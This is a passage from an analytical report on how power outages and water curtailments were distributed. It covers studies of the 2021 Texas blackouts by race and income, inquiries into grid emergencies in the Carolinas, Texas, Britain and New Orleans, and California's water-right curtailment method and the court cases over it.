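The researchers then used a regression to compare areas within the same county. In one version, each extra percentage point of minority population raised the odds of losing power by about 1%, and each extra $10,000 of median income raised them by 7.8%. When a second version let the effect of race vary with income, most of the racial gap appeared in wealthy areas, and race made little difference in poor ones. This version predicted a 30% to 35% chance of an outage in the wealthiest white areas and a 70% to 80% chance in equally wealthy minority areas.

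The first estimate had shown the opposite pattern, with a fourfold gap in poor areas and a threefold gap in wealthy ones. Both analyses used satellite images of the same storm, so findings about how race and income combine seem to depend heavily on how researchers process the images and build the model. The overall gap is more reliable, since it appears in both analyses. Part of it arose because outages were concentrated in southern and eastern counties, where more minority residents live.

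*Power Outage and Environmental Justice in Winter Storm Uri* found a much weaker relationship. It used images from a single night, 16 February, and covered 4,182 census tracts, which are larger than block groups. The correlation between a tract's Hispanic share and its outages was 0.083. This is statistically significant because there are so many tracts, but Hispanic share accounts for only about 0.7% of the variation in outages between them. Neither Black share nor median income correlated significantly with outages. Between counties, the correlation with Hispanic share was 0.33, which again suggests that much of the pattern is regional. The paper also gives two different cut-offs for a dark pixel, a 26% fall in brightness in the abstract and a fall to 26% of normal in the formula in the text.

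### Phone signals in Houston

In *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) estimated outages in Harris County, which includes Houston, from the number of active mobile phones in each of its 786 census tracts, because they could not get detailed outage records. Phone activity falls during an outage because batteries run down, masts fail and people leave home.

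In 106 tracts, daytime activity dropped almost to nothing. These tracts had a median household income of $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county. Their median Black population share was 20%, compared with 12%, and their median Hispanic share was 44%, compared with 38%. But activity did not fall in one tract that was 94% Hispanic and had a median income of $32,285, and it fell by about 40% in another that was 94% white and had a median income of $226,602.

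Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, used the same kind of phone data to measure how long each tract took to recover. Across all tracts, they found no significant difference by income, race or ethnicity. They then found that among tracts where activity had fallen by at least 70%, the poorest quarter took about three days longer to recover than the rest. The gap for tracts that were more than 80% Hispanic was nearly as large but not statistically significant. Searching subgroups after finding no overall difference increases the likelihood of finding one by chance, so the subgroup result needs confirmation from another source.

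Coleman and colleagues also compared the deliberate outages in Texas with the outages in Louisiana after Hurricane Ida, where wind had brought down the lines. On one index, the Texas outages were 3.5% to 20% more unequal between areas than the hurricane outages. On a second index, Texas scored 0.42, between coastal Louisiana at 0.27 and inland Louisiana at 0.52. The claim that deliberate outages are more unequal than storm outages therefore depends on the index used, and on comparing phone signals in one state with utility records in another.

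Phone activity is a doubtful measure of power outages because it also falls when icy roads keep people away from shops and offices, and because people with car chargers may keep using their phones when their homes lose power.

### Counties and households

Utilities do report outage totals by county. *The 2021 Texas Power Crisis* (Flores, McBrien and colleagues, 2022) used purchased hourly figures covering more than 97% of customers in the state. It counted an outage as severe if it lasted at least 24 hours and affected either 10,000 customers or 20% of the county's customers. Under the 10,000-customer definition, the odds of a severe outage rose by 16% for every five-percentage-point increase in the Hispanic share of the population. Under the 20% definition, there was no such relationship at 24 hours, but one appeared at 48 hours. Neither definition showed a difference by the Black share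 of the population or by an index of social vulnerability that includes poverty.

The two definitions measure different things. Ten thousand customers are half of a county with 20,000 customers but only 1% of a county with a million, so the first definition counts a fairly small problem in a big city as severe.

Flores and colleagues also analysed an internet survey of 1,038 Texans, which was not representative of the state. Black respondents had 67% higher odds than white respondents of having been without power for more than a day in the past year. The odds were nearly twice as high for households with electric medical equipment as for those without it. Yet the counties with the most users of such equipment had fewer severe outages. This may be partly because the county data covered only people on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people. Even so, the contrast shows that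 an area average can be a poor guide to the households in it.

The most direct evidence on households comes from *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which analysed answers from 753 randomly selected households in a telephone survey of eight metropolitan areas. After adjustment for income, housing, local weather and other factors, Black households had been without power for an average of 58.6 hours, compared with 34.8 hours for white households. Families with children also had longer outages. Hispanic households did not differ significantly from white ones, and income had no effect. The main weaknesses are that only 81 of the households were Black, half of the people contacted did not complete the survey, and the interviews took place five months after the outage.

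| Study | Evidence | By race or ethnicity | By income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvallo and colleagues | Night lights, block groups | 47% lost power in high-minority areas, 10–11% in white ones | Small difference |
| Shah and colleagues | Night lights, block groups | 33% against 18–19% | None in the averages; richer areas worse off after adjustment |
| *Power Outage and Environmental Justice in Winter Storm Uri* | Night lights, census tracts | Correlation of 0.083 with Hispanic share | None |
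| Lee and colleagues | Phone activity, Houston tracts | Hardest-hit tracts 20% Black, county 12% | Hardest-hit tracts poorer |
| Coleman and colleagues | Phone activity, Houston tracts | None across all tracts | None across all tracts |
| Flores and colleagues | Utility totals, counties | Odds 16% higher per five points of Hispanic share, on one of two definitions | None |
| Grineski and colleagues | Survey of households | 58.6 hours for Black households, 34.8 for white | None |

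The studies that compare areas mostly find that Hispanic communities were hit harder, while the two household surveys find that Black families were. Both could be right, because many Hispanic Texans live in regions where the outages were worst. That would produce a gap between areas even if Hispanic families fared no worse than their neighbours.

### Why a hospital's neighbours keep their power

The usual explanation for unequal outages is that utilities spare circuits serving hospitals and other critical sites, as in California. Other customers on those circuits also keep their power, and the remaining circuits share the whole cut. This explanation doesn't involve any decision about race or income.

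Suppose a utility has 100 circuits that each use 10 megawatts, and 40 of them are exempt from cuts because they serve a critical site. If it must shed 200 megawatts, it rotates the cuts among the other 60 circuits, switching off 20 at a time, so each is off a third of the time. In general, each unprotected circuit is off for a share S / (L − P) of the time, where S is the power to shed, L the total load and P the protected load. If the utility must shed 600 megawatts, all 60 circuits must stay off and rotation stops. Without exemptions, each of the 100 circuits would be off 60% of the time.

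On the first afternoon of the 2021 outages, the head of Austin's utility, Jackie Sargent, said staff had already switched off every circuit except those near hospitals, fire stations, water plants and other essential sites, The Austin Chronicle reported in *Austin Energy Says Those Without Power Could Stay That Way Through Tonight* (2021). The utility had to shed more than 700 megawatts for three days, compared with 158 megawatts for six hours in the 2011 storm, according to the Austin Monitor. ERCOT similarly told legislators, in slides reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair, that utilities across the state had little room to rotate outages because so much generation had failed and so many circuits carried critical load.

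Fort Worth Weekly (2021) reported that most residents of Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth, lost power either completely or hardly at all. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to favour wealthy neighbourhoods, and one affluent gated community had no power for days.

Skibell and Lee (2021), in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, obtained Austin's outage figures by ZIP code for the morning of 16 February. Downtown, 8% of customers had lost power, compared with between 62% and 77% in two neighbouring ZIP codes of East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents. Local officials trace the lack of critical sites there to segregation, including a 1928 city ordinance that created a "Negro District" east of downtown. But in some wealthy suburbs on the edge of the city, 89% to 100% of customers had lost power, and outages across the whole service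 area had no significant correlation with income. The critical-circuit explanation fits this pattern well, since wealthy suburbs may also lack critical sites such as hospitals.

Statistical studies have found that having a critical site nearby lowers the chance of an outage only slightly, if at all. Carvallo and colleagues estimated that a critical site in a block group lowered the chance by 0% to 6%. Shah and colleagues found 16% lower odds, which would reduce a 33% chance of an outage to about 29%. Both teams conclude that critical sites do not explain the racial gap in outages. Flores and colleagues found no link between outages and the number of hospitals in a county.

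These tests are too crude to rule the explanation out. A circuit can run through several block groups, so a hospital may protect homes in a neighboring block group while homes across the street from it, on another circuit, lose power. A test based only on whether a block group contains a hospital would misclassify both sets of homes. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

Protected circuits could also explain the later satellite estimate with only a modest difference in where people live. If every unprotected circuit was off, the estimated outage rates of 33% in high-minority areas and 19% in white areas would mean that 67% and 81% of people, respectively, were on protected circuits. The earlier figures of 47% and 11% would require 53% and 89%, which is harder to believe. Carvallo and colleagues did find that, among poor and middle-income areas, white areas had more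 than four times as many critical sites per person as areas with larger minority populations.

Two energy experts told Skibell and Lee that the best remedy is to divide the grid into smaller circuits, so that keeping a hospital's power on no longer means keeping it on for thousands of other customers. Smart meters could in principle switch off homes individually, as in the simulations of Nigerian households. But one of the experts, Joshua Rhodes of the University of Texas, said the systems behind the state's meters could handle only a couple of thousand shut-off requests a day.

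### Storm damage and missing records

Satellite images show which neighbourhoods were dark but not why. Ice may have broken a line, or a utility may have cut the power deliberately. If lines in minority areas are older or less well maintained, the same racial gap could appear even if utilities rotated outages fairly. Lee and colleagues interpret their results as inequality in how utilities managed the outages, but phone signals alone can't show that. Shah and colleagues are more careful and list several possible causes, including failures of local equipment, long-term underinvestment and biased choices by utilities.

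The available data can do little to separate these causes. In their model, being on ERCOT's grid seemed to triple the odds of an outage when they compared areas across the state, but to lower the odds by about 35% when they compared areas within the same county.

Switching records for each circuit, matched to addresses, would settle much of the question of who was cut off. Utilities in San Antonio and Houston refused to give Skibell and Lee neighbourhood figures. Oncor, which serves Dallas, said it had no breakdown by ZIP code, although its chief executive told legislators that outages had been roughly even between the city's historically Black south and historically white north. Nobody outside the company can check his claim without the records. Utilities have security reasons to keep lists of critical circuits private, but they could publish hours of outage by neighbourhood without revealing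 which circuit serves a hospital.

### Schedules that are unequal by design

Texas utilities aimed to share the outages, but in some countries the schedule gives certain neighbourhoods less power, so a gap between areas may be intended.

Distribution companies in Pakistan schedule longer outages on feeders where more customers steal electricity or leave bills unpaid. The argument for this is that if customers pay for only 40 of every 100 units sent down a feeder, the company loses money on it and has less to spend on power for everyone. Longer outages limit the loss and are meant to give residents a reason to pay.

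The objection to cutting power to a whole feeder over unpaid bills is that customers who pay suffer for their neighbours' debts. If 600 of the 1,000 similar homes on a feeder do not pay, the other 400 lose power for just as long. The incentive to pay is also weak. One more paying household lowers the share of non-payers only from 60% to 59.9%, and its own outages stay the same. Disconnecting individual debtors would be fairer, but it does not stop people who bypass the meter by hooking a wire onto the line.

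Nigerian regulators sort feeders into bands by hours of supply, and customers in bands with more hours pay a higher tariff. People with poor service therefore don't pay the full price for it, and customers can check whether they receive the promised hours. But because a band applies to a whole feeder, the rule allocates power by the neighbourhood's ability to pay, not the individual customer's. A poor family on a well-supplied feeder must pay the high tariff, while a shopkeeper on a badly supplied one cannot buy more hours at any price.

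South Africa has used two systems of power cuts. During a national shortage, load shedding cuts off areas in turn, in published stages and on a timetable. Separately, the national utility, Eskom, cuts power at busy hours in areas with overloaded local equipment, many of them townships. These cuts have a sound technical purpose, because an overloaded transformer can fail and leave the area dark for much longer, and disconnecting a suburb elsewhere would not relieve it. But households in these areas that pay their bills face these cuts in addition to the national outages. The overload may be due to illegal connections, but it may also be because the utility installed too little capacity.

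Studies that look only at the national timetable can also miss inequality caused by local cuts. If a suburb and a township each lose two hours under the timetable, and the township loses another four to local cuts, such a study would record a two-hour loss for both.

### Household water by income

Water restrictions raise a similar measurement problem, because cities usually limit household use instead of cutting households off in turn. In Cape Town, wealthy households used far more water than poor ones before the drought that peaked in 2018, and they made the largest cuts during it. Whether that was fair depends on the measure. In a hypothetical example, a wealthy household cuts its use from 1,000 litres a day to 500, and a poor one from 300 to 240. The wealthy household saves a larger share (50% against 20%) but still uses more than twice as much. It may have stopped watering a lawn, while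 the poor household may have had less water for washing.

Meter readings can hide further differences. If three people live in the wealthy house and eight share the poor family's tap, the restricted amounts are 167 and 30 litres per person. A household that drills a borehole also appears to save water, because the city's meter doesn't record water from the borehole. Only some families can afford to drill, so meter readings will tend to overstate how much the rich cut back.

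## What inquiries into grid emergencies found

Control-room logs record what switched off the power and when, which satellite images of outages cannot show. Regulators and grid companies published such logs, or detailed accounts based on them, after emergencies in Great Britain in 2019, Texas in 2021, the Carolinas in 2022 and New Orleans in 2025. All four grids avoided total collapse, but the arrangements for keeping outages short and sparing critical users were much less successful.

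### Duke Energy, 24 December 2022

Duke Energy supplies 2.7 million customers in North and South Carolina through two utilities, Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress. On Christmas Eve 2022 it ordered its first rotating outages there, and about 15% of its customers lost power, according to Utility Dive. The most detailed account is the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report* (2023).

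On the morning of 23 December, Duke forecast a peak of 33,273 megawatts for the next day, and it did not update that figure as the cold deepened. Demand would have reached about 36,500 megawatts. Duke's meteorologists had warned on 22 December that its models might underestimate the combined effect of wind and cold. Power stations with a combined capacity of 5,326 megawatts were unavailable, some because instruments had frozen, and suppliers outside the Carolinas cut back deliveries that Duke had already bought.

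Duke's Rotational Load Shed tool selects circuits, disconnects them, restores them after 15 to 30 minutes and moves the outage to other circuits. INDY Week reported that Duke had used it since 2017 and tested it on 12 December. The tool failed at both utilities, at different times.

| Time (a.m.) | Duke Energy Carolinas | Duke Energy Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6:14 | Control centre orders a cut of 400 megawatts | |
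| 6:25 | | Control centre orders a cut of 600 |
| 6:27 | Tool makes the cut | |
| 6:50 | | Tool makes the cut |
| 6:57 | | Tool stops responding while trying to restore power; staff disable it |
| 7:00–7:01 | Tool cuts another 600 | |
| 7:10 | | Control centre orders another 200, which staff cut by hand |
| 7:52 | | Staff cut about 111 on the high-voltage network |
| 7:54 | Tool fails on an order for 300 more; staff disable it | |

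The tool had 234 circuits offline at 6:45 a.m., according to INDY Week. Duke Energy Carolinas had cut only the first 400 megawatts by then. It eventually cut 1,000 megawatts, which at the same ratio probably took nearly 600 circuits offline. Staff then had to restore the circuits by hand.

The order to shed load ended at about 10 a.m., but many customers didn't get their power back until the afternoon, and about 5% got it back after 4 p.m. The last outage ended at 7:34 the next morning. In South Carolina, 94,893 customers lost power, for just under three hours on average.

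Duke asked the public to save electricity at 4:43 a.m. but did not announce the outages until 7:25, an hour after they began. It sent messages promising that power would return within 30 to 60 minutes, although the tool at Duke Energy Progress had already been down for 28 minutes. Some customers had been told 15 minutes, according to Axios' *Duke Energy explains why it ruined North Carolina’s Christmas Eve* (2023). Customers looking for information overloaded the website and app. Floyd McKissick, a North Carolina utilities commissioner, wanted a better warning system so that elderly people and those with medical needs could prepare, WFDD reported.

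The tool could pass a test and fail twelve days later because Duke had tested it only in simulation, to avoid cutting off real customers, and never with cuts as large as those on 24 December. A software update had also created conflicts with other programs that the tool depended on.

The regulator's account also shows how the shortage fell on some customers and not others. Shortly after 5 a.m., a 501-megawatt power station that supplied municipal utilities failed. Duke's rules allow it to cut off such wholesale customers in an emergency, but the company said it had no practical way to do so in time. Instead, it covered their shortfall and disconnected its own retail customers. It also did not use its residential programmes for reducing demand, which might have replaced some of the forced outages with cuts that households had agreed to.

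### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, the software and switches mostly carried out operators' commands, but the list of sites to keep powered left out some gas facilities. Many gas wells, processing plants and compressor stations run on grid electricity, and many power stations run on the gas they supply. When utilities disconnected circuits to reduce demand, they cut power to some of these gas sites. Power stations then received less gas and generated less electricity, which worsened the shortage.

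Suppose a compressor station uses 5 megawatts and moves enough gas to run a 300-megawatt power station. Disconnecting the compressor station cuts demand by 5 megawatts, but if the power station then runs out of gas, the grid loses 300 megawatts of supply. The shortfall is then 295 megawatts larger than before, so the operator has to disconnect more circuits, which may include another compressor station.

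FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, investigated the storm together. They found that most of the gas production and processing sites they surveyed were not on a list that protected them from load shedding. Many gas companies had never applied to their utility for protection, and some applied during the storm. Other gas sites had joined a programme that paid them to give up power in an emergency.

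The feedback between power cuts and gas shortages made the crisis worse, but gas output was already falling because wells and equipment had frozen. The inquiry attributed only about a fifth of the decline to lost electricity. Many power stations also failed because their own equipment froze.

The Texas grid came close to collapse early on 15 February. Frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 at which relays automatically begin disconnecting load. It stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes below that level, generators could have started disconnecting to avoid damage. Utilities were ordered to cut more load, which brought the frequency back up. At the worst point, they were shedding 20,000 megawatts.

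The relays also made it harder to rotate outages. Texas utilities must keep about a quarter of their load on circuits with under-frequency relays, and they normally leave those circuits out of rotating outages so that the relays can still cut load if frequency falls again. Utilities also protected the circuits around hospitals, which left fewer circuits to rotate outages among.

A Texas law passed in June 2021 required regulators to identify critical gas sites. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, now makes operators of these sites file their details twice a year, and utilities use the information to update their lists. An early draft of the rule would have let companies opt out for a $150 fee, but the commission tightened it after legislators objected.

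A longer list means more time without power for everyone else. In the earlier example of a utility that sheds a fifth of its load, protecting ten more of its 100 circuits for gas sites would leave each unprotected circuit off 40% of the time instead of a third. This is justified if the gas sites keep power stations running, but not if the list fills up with small wells that hardly affect supply.

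### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

The British outage happened too fast for anyone to choose whom to cut. At 4:52 p.m. lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line recovered within seconds, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas power station lost output almost at once, and many small generators disconnected automatically. The grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts in little more than a minute, but the operator held about 1,000 in reserve.

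Frequency fell from 50 hertz to 48.8, which triggered the first group of relays. They cut off about 1.1 million customers. Frequency was back to normal about five minutes after the lightning strike, and distribution companies had reconnected everyone within 45 minutes.

The relays prevented a larger blackout, but they removed only about 900 megawatts, or 3% of demand, when the first stage was meant to remove 5%. This was partly because many circuits now carry solar panels and other small generators. Disconnecting such a circuit removes supply along with demand, so on a sunny afternoon it may barely reduce the load on the grid. A relay plan therefore goes out of date as people install panels.

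The relays also cut off Newcastle Airport. The worst disruption was on the railways, where the relays had not cut the power supply to the tracks. About 60 trains in and around London shut down because their own software reacted to the low frequency, so a list of protected circuits would not have helped. Drivers could not restart many of the trains, and passengers waited for technicians to arrive.

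Ofgem, the British energy regulator, also found that two distribution companies had begun reconnecting customers before the system operator gave permission. They agreed to pay £1.5 million. Early reconnection can bring demand back before there is enough generation and trigger the relays again.

Under-frequency relays cannot stop every kind of collapse. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the relays disconnected customers as designed, but the grid still failed. Voltage had risen too high and generators were shutting down one after another, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further.

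### New Orleans, 25 May 2025

MISO, which runs the grid in parts of 15 US states, ordered two Louisiana utilities, Entergy and Cleco, to shed about 600 megawatts on a Sunday afternoon. This affected about 102,771 customers, according to a resolution summarised on BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation.

Few transmission lines run into southeastern Louisiana, and a tornado had put a major one out of service in March. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), four generating units were down for planned maintenance and eight more had failed or shut down unexpectedly. The state regulator's staff later calculated that more than half of the area's generation was unavailable.

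No line was overloaded when MISO gave the order. Its software simulates the failure of another line, and at 4 p.m. it showed that losing one line would load a second to more than 125% of its emergency rating. MISO's procedure then allows 15 minutes to study whether the failure could spread. The study did not reach a solution, so the procedure required MISO to treat the case as an emergency and correct it within 30 minutes.

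Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) gives the sequence in local time:

- 12:56 p.m.: MISO tells Entergy that rerouting power through the network would remove the problem entirely.
- 3:59: MISO declares a transmission emergency but asks for no action.
- 4:20: MISO orders Entergy to "shed 500 MWs of load in the Slidell and New Orleans areas".
- 4:25: Entergy asks about the rerouting plan and learns that it will no longer work.
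- 4:33: Entergy's distribution staff begin to disconnect circuits.
- 4:39: They have cut only 75 megawatts. Transmission staff tell them to stop and start opening breakers on the high-voltage network.
- 4:53: The simulated overload falls below 125%.
- 6:03: Entergy starts restoring power.
- 10:41: The last customers have power again.

The order named no substations, and Slidell is mostly Cleco's territory. Entergy had a rotation tool and grouped its circuits by area, but staff could not match the order to any of the tool's plans. The distribution centre also reported that the tool did not contain 500 megawatts to cut. Staff believed they had to relay MISO's wording exactly and were unsure whether they could question it.

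Every year Entergy ranks its distribution circuits by how critical their customers are to public safety. It used this ranking to cut the first 75 of 458 megawatts. For the rest, about five sixths of the total, transmission staff chose high-voltage breakers that would relieve the threatened line quickly without making other problems worse. These breakers feed whole areas, so the ranking of individual circuits no longer determined who lost power. A state commissioner said at the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *B&E Open Session* (2025) in June that some health centres had lost power.

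Another commissioner, Jean-Paul Coussan, asked at the same meeting whether automation or AI had made the decision. Todd Hillman of MISO answered that computers run simulations but trained people check the results and call the utilities. The procedure left those people little to decide, because a fixed rule led to the order once the simulation passed 125% and the study failed. Neither MISO nor Entergy used the time to choose the least harmful cuts.

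### How much warning the utilities had

Accounts of the warning before the New Orleans outage range from three minutes to almost fifteen, mainly because they measure different things.

| Account | Warning | How it is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Entergy's log | 13 minutes | From the order at 4:20 to the first disconnections at 4:33 |
| MISO, in June | About 8 minutes | Time left of the 30 minutes when MISO gave the order |
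| State regulator's staff, in October | Less than 15 minutes | Time left to act after MISO's study |
| Resolution summarised by BillTrack50 | 3 minutes | Not explained |

MISO also told Entergy of an emergency 21 minutes before the order, but Entergy still expected the rerouting plan to work. Staff of the Louisiana Public Service Commission reported in October that Cleco had no warning before its order (*B&E Open Session*, 2025). MISO puts that order at 4:30 p.m., while Cleco (2025) puts it at 5 p.m. About 25,000 Cleco customers lost power for less than two hours, and the company said it had no time to warn them, according to ALT 92.3's *Cleco provides update after thousands lost power on the Northshore* (2025).

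A few more minutes would have made little difference to a household. But the simulated overload had been climbing since about 10 a.m. or noon, from 110% to 115% and then 125%, according to Lane Sisung, a consultant to the state regulator. During that time, MISO could have asked the public to turn down air conditioners, and Entergy could have worked out which circuits to cut. MISO officials accepted in June that they should have communicated the risk much sooner.

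The organisations also disagreed about the cause. MISO at first blamed high temperatures and higher-than-expected demand, in a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association. Entergy's review found that forecast errors played no part and that heat did not contribute significantly. By June, MISO's J.T. Smith was calling the forecasts generally good and blaming models that had failed to show how serious conditions would become. Entergy's account therefore seems closer to the truth, although it also suits Entergy, since MISO was responsible for the order.

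Soon after the outage, Entergy conceded in *A message to customers in South Louisiana* that it had not carried out the cuts satisfactorily. But its August review concluded that staff had acted reasonably and would take the same steps again in the same circumstances.

### Customers paid to be interruptible

Some industrial customers pay less for electricity because they agree to give it up in an emergency. None of them had to give up power before Entergy started cutting off households. Commissioner Eric Skrmetta said that Entergy had about 480 megawatts of such contracts, which might have prevented the outage, and asked why these customers should keep their discount.

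Smith gave much lower figures for what MISO could have used. About 400 megawatts were on its register, of which 160 were available that Sunday. Every available customer needed more than four hours' notice, so by the time of the order it was too late to call on any of them.

If these figures are right, the contracts could have covered at most about a quarter of the 600-megawatt cut, and only if the customers were in the right part of the network. MISO would also have had to call them before about 12:20 p.m., when it still expected the rerouting plan to work. Skrmetta's criticism is still fair, because customers who accept a discount for being cut first should be cut before people who never agreed to it. But a contract that requires four hours' notice cannot guarantee this in an emergency that operators must fix in 30 minutes.

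Ordinary customers received no compensation from MISO. Its lawyer told the regulator in October that MISO's rules do not allow payments for interruptions.

### What happens when people take over

Manual takeover protected the grid. Duke's staff kept cutting load after the tool failed, and Entergy's staff removed the threat to the line 20 minutes after they started. But the tools were also meant to limit how long each customer went without power and to protect critical circuits, and staff working under time pressure could not do this as well by hand.

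Entergy and Duke both found it harder to restore power than to cut it. Entergy needed 20 minutes to make its cuts and more than four and a half hours to reverse them. MISO allowed the load to be reconnected in stages to avoid overloading the network again, and several companies had to coordinate the switching of high-voltage breakers. At Duke, staff had to do the switching that the tool would have done. Britain restored power much faster because generation recovered within minutes and the relays had cut only a small share of demand.

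Customers had trouble getting information during the outages. Entergy's outage map and app slowed down under heavy traffic, as Duke's website had, and outsiders complained to Entergy before some of its own response teams knew about the outage. Entergy's communication plan depended on a warning from MISO that never came.

### Which repairs anyone has tested

Duke installed a patch for its tool and had tested it in simulation by August 2023, but earlier simulation had failed to reveal the original fault. Duke could run the software at full scale on live data while blocking the final command to the switches. This would expose conflicts with other programs without cutting off anyone's power, but it would not show whether hundreds of switches respond.

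The company committed to 101 corrective actions, starting with the tool, WSOC-TV reported. It gave the South Carolina regulator its plan but marked the whole document confidential, so the public cannot check which actions it has finished. The regulator advised the company to chart every program the tool depends on and use the chart to decide what to test after each update.

The Texas registration rules are easier to check on paper, because a site is either on a utility's list or not. Only another severe shortage can show whether they work. Texas did not order rotating outages during the December 2022 storm, so that storm did not test the new lists.

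In Britain, the owners of the Hornsea wind farm updated its control software the day after the outage. The trains' manufacturer developed a fix that would let drivers restart the trains without a technician. Both fixes address specific faults that engineers can reproduce. Updating the relay plan is harder because demand on each circuit changes with the weather and time of day.

For New Orleans, the regulator's staff proposed that MISO raise an alarm when a simulated overload reaches 125% and order cuts only at about 150%. The extra step would give utilities time to warn customers and use their priority lists. But a line would not last long at 150%, as the staff acknowledged, so waiting could make the consequences much worse if another line did fail. MISO told the commission in October 2025 that it would adopt a very similar process, after consulting its members.

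After the outage, MISO issued so many advisories that Coussan questioned their effect, and Hillman agreed that MISO had probably overcompensated. Entergy planned clearer procedures for handling vague orders, earlier calls to interruptible customers and drills that include MISO. It already held two load-shedding drills a year, one on local emergencies, and wants MISO to join them because MISO's order in May lacked details. MISO also planned a study, starting in 2026, of areas with too few lines and power stations, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025). More lines or local generation would make load-shedding orders less likely, but they take years to build.

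## What water agencies' records and court cases show

A drought can last for years, long enough for users to challenge an agency's calculations in court. In California, on the Colorado River and in Cape Town, water allocation depended heavily on figures that look routine, such as a farm's reported water use or a forecast of a lake's level.

### How California works out who must stop

The State Water Board's spreadsheet for the Delta watershed works in four steps:

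1. Estimate the river's natural flow, without dams and diversions. For past months, analysts start from the measured flow, subtract imported water, and add back upstream diversions, evaporation and changes in storage. For the weeks ahead, they use forecasts based on snowpack and weather. Water released from reservoirs does not count, because it belongs to whoever stored it.
2. Add up demand, mostly from what right holders reported taking in 2018, a fairly dry year. If a fifth of the water usually drains back to the river, only 80% of the reported amount counts.
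3. Rank the demands. Riparian users generally come first, then appropriative users by the date of their right.
4. Subtract each demand in turn until the water runs out, and curtail the rights that remain.

In an invented example, four appropriative rights share a river with a forecast flow of 70 units.

| Right | Date | Reported demand | Water left when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1880 | 30 | 70 |
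| B | 1905 | 25 | 40 |
| C | 1925 | 20 | 15 |
| D | 1960 | 25 | 0 |

D has to stop. Only 15 of C's 20 units are available, so the board's autumn 2021 rule would stop C too and leave those 15 units unused. The rule in force from February 2022 lets C continue. If C takes all 20 units, either someone else is 5 units short or the extra 5 come out of reservoir releases meant for other purposes.

The choice of forecast also affects who has to stop. In the summer of 2021 the board used a cautious forecast, which the river had a 90% chance of exceeding, and in the wet season it used the median. If the median forecast in the example were 80 units, 5 units would be left for D, and under the later rule nobody would have to stop.

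The cut-off could move quickly. In the Delta itself, a holder of a 1950 water right had to stop diverting on 17 August 2022, could resume by 20 September, and had to stop again on 19 October for about a day. Holders followed these changes by email or on the board's website.

Until January 2023, the calculation pooled supply and demand across each of two large river basins. The board could therefore curtail a right on one tributary to serve users on another, even if the saved water could never reach them. Water users objected, and staff changed the method so that each demand counts only against supplies upstream of it. But the board had suspended all curtailments in December 2022 and never reimposed them, so the change helped no one in that drought.

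### How reporting errors move the line

Water right holders report their own use, and the board does not routinely check the figures when they arrive. An error in a senior holder's report can change which junior rights the board curtails.

| A's reported demand | Left for B | Left for C | Left for D | Who must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (correct) | 40 | 15 | 0 | D |
| 60 (the same water reported twice) | 10 | 0 | 0 | C and D |
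| 3 (misplaced decimal point) | 67 | 42 | 22 | Nobody |

In the second case, C loses water that it could have used. In the third, four users keep taking 100 units from a river that has 70. A mistake by D, the most junior holder, would not affect the others.

Staff checked about 580 of the 12,000 main records. The checked records covered roughly 90% of the water but less than 10% of the users. Staff found wrong units, misplaced decimal points, the same water reported under two rights, and hydropower flows counted as consumption. Some right holders seemed to have entered the maximum their right allowed instead of a measurement. Staff corrected what they could and had reviewed about 800 more records by August 2022, but some holders never answered their questions.

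Better meters would help. State law required large users to install measuring devices by January 2018, but in March 2021 only 57% of the 244 largest consumptive water rights outside the Delta proper had both a device and a data file on record.

Where the data were uncertain, staff mostly chose assumptions that led to fewer curtailments, so mistakes are more likely to harm senior users and stored water than junior users. Some choices are harder to defend. The spreadsheet counts about 4,000 small rights, such as those for stock ponds, as having no demand, yet their holders still receive curtailment orders. It also largely leaves out at least ten areas where officials called watermasters oversee diversions, and users there did not get the 2021 orders.

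### The fine that failed

The 2021 spreadsheet replaced a simpler analysis that had failed in the previous drought. In June 2015 the board told holders of rights dating from 1903 or later to stop diverting water immediately and to confirm that they had stopped. Many of these rights predated December 1914, when a state law began to require permits for new appropriations.

Byron-Bethany Irrigation District supplied about 160 growers and 15,000 residents. The state water board said the district kept diverting water for two weeks after the notice, and the board's prosecutors proposed a $1.5 million fine. The hearing officers found that the prosecutors could not prove their case because of "inconsistencies in the water availability analysis" (Los Angeles Times, *Water board moves to dismiss record fine against irrigation district*, 2016). The board dropped the fine in June 2016 and planned a workshop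 on improving its calculations (Los Angeles Times, *State water board drops record $1.5-million drought fine*, 2016).

Staff had prepared the analysis as a forecasting tool, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Hearings Program* page. A watershed-wide forecast can be good enough to warn thousands of users that water is running short, but to fine one district, the prosecutors had to show that no water was available under its water right on the days it pumped.

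### What the courts decided

The users' lawsuits raised two separate questions: whether they had a right to be heard beforehand, and whether the board had authority over the oldest water rights.

The Sacramento court ruled in July 2015 that the board had to hold a hearing before ordering users to stop taking water and to certify that they had stopped. Within days, the board withdrew the order from its notices and left the rest as information about the shortage, which the court accepted. After a trial in 2018, another court also found that the board had violated due process because it had given users no chance to challenge the basis for the notices. The board did not appeal this part of the decision.

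The board did appeal the ruling on its authority, and lost. In *California Water Curtailment Cases* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that the law the board had relied on did not let it respond to a general shortage by curtailing a whole class of valid pre-1914 water rights. The board could still act against a holder who took more than their own right allowed. The court did not consider whether the board's figures were correct.

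California law lets the board adopt emergency regulations in a drought, and the judges said that the 2015 cuts "might well have been within its authority" if it had done so. In August 2021, before the ruling, the board adopted an emergency regulation that named the new spreadsheet method, and mailed orders covering nearly 17,000 rights to about 6,000 holders. The San Joaquin Tributaries Authority (2021) asked a court to set the regulation aside.

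### Objections to the new method

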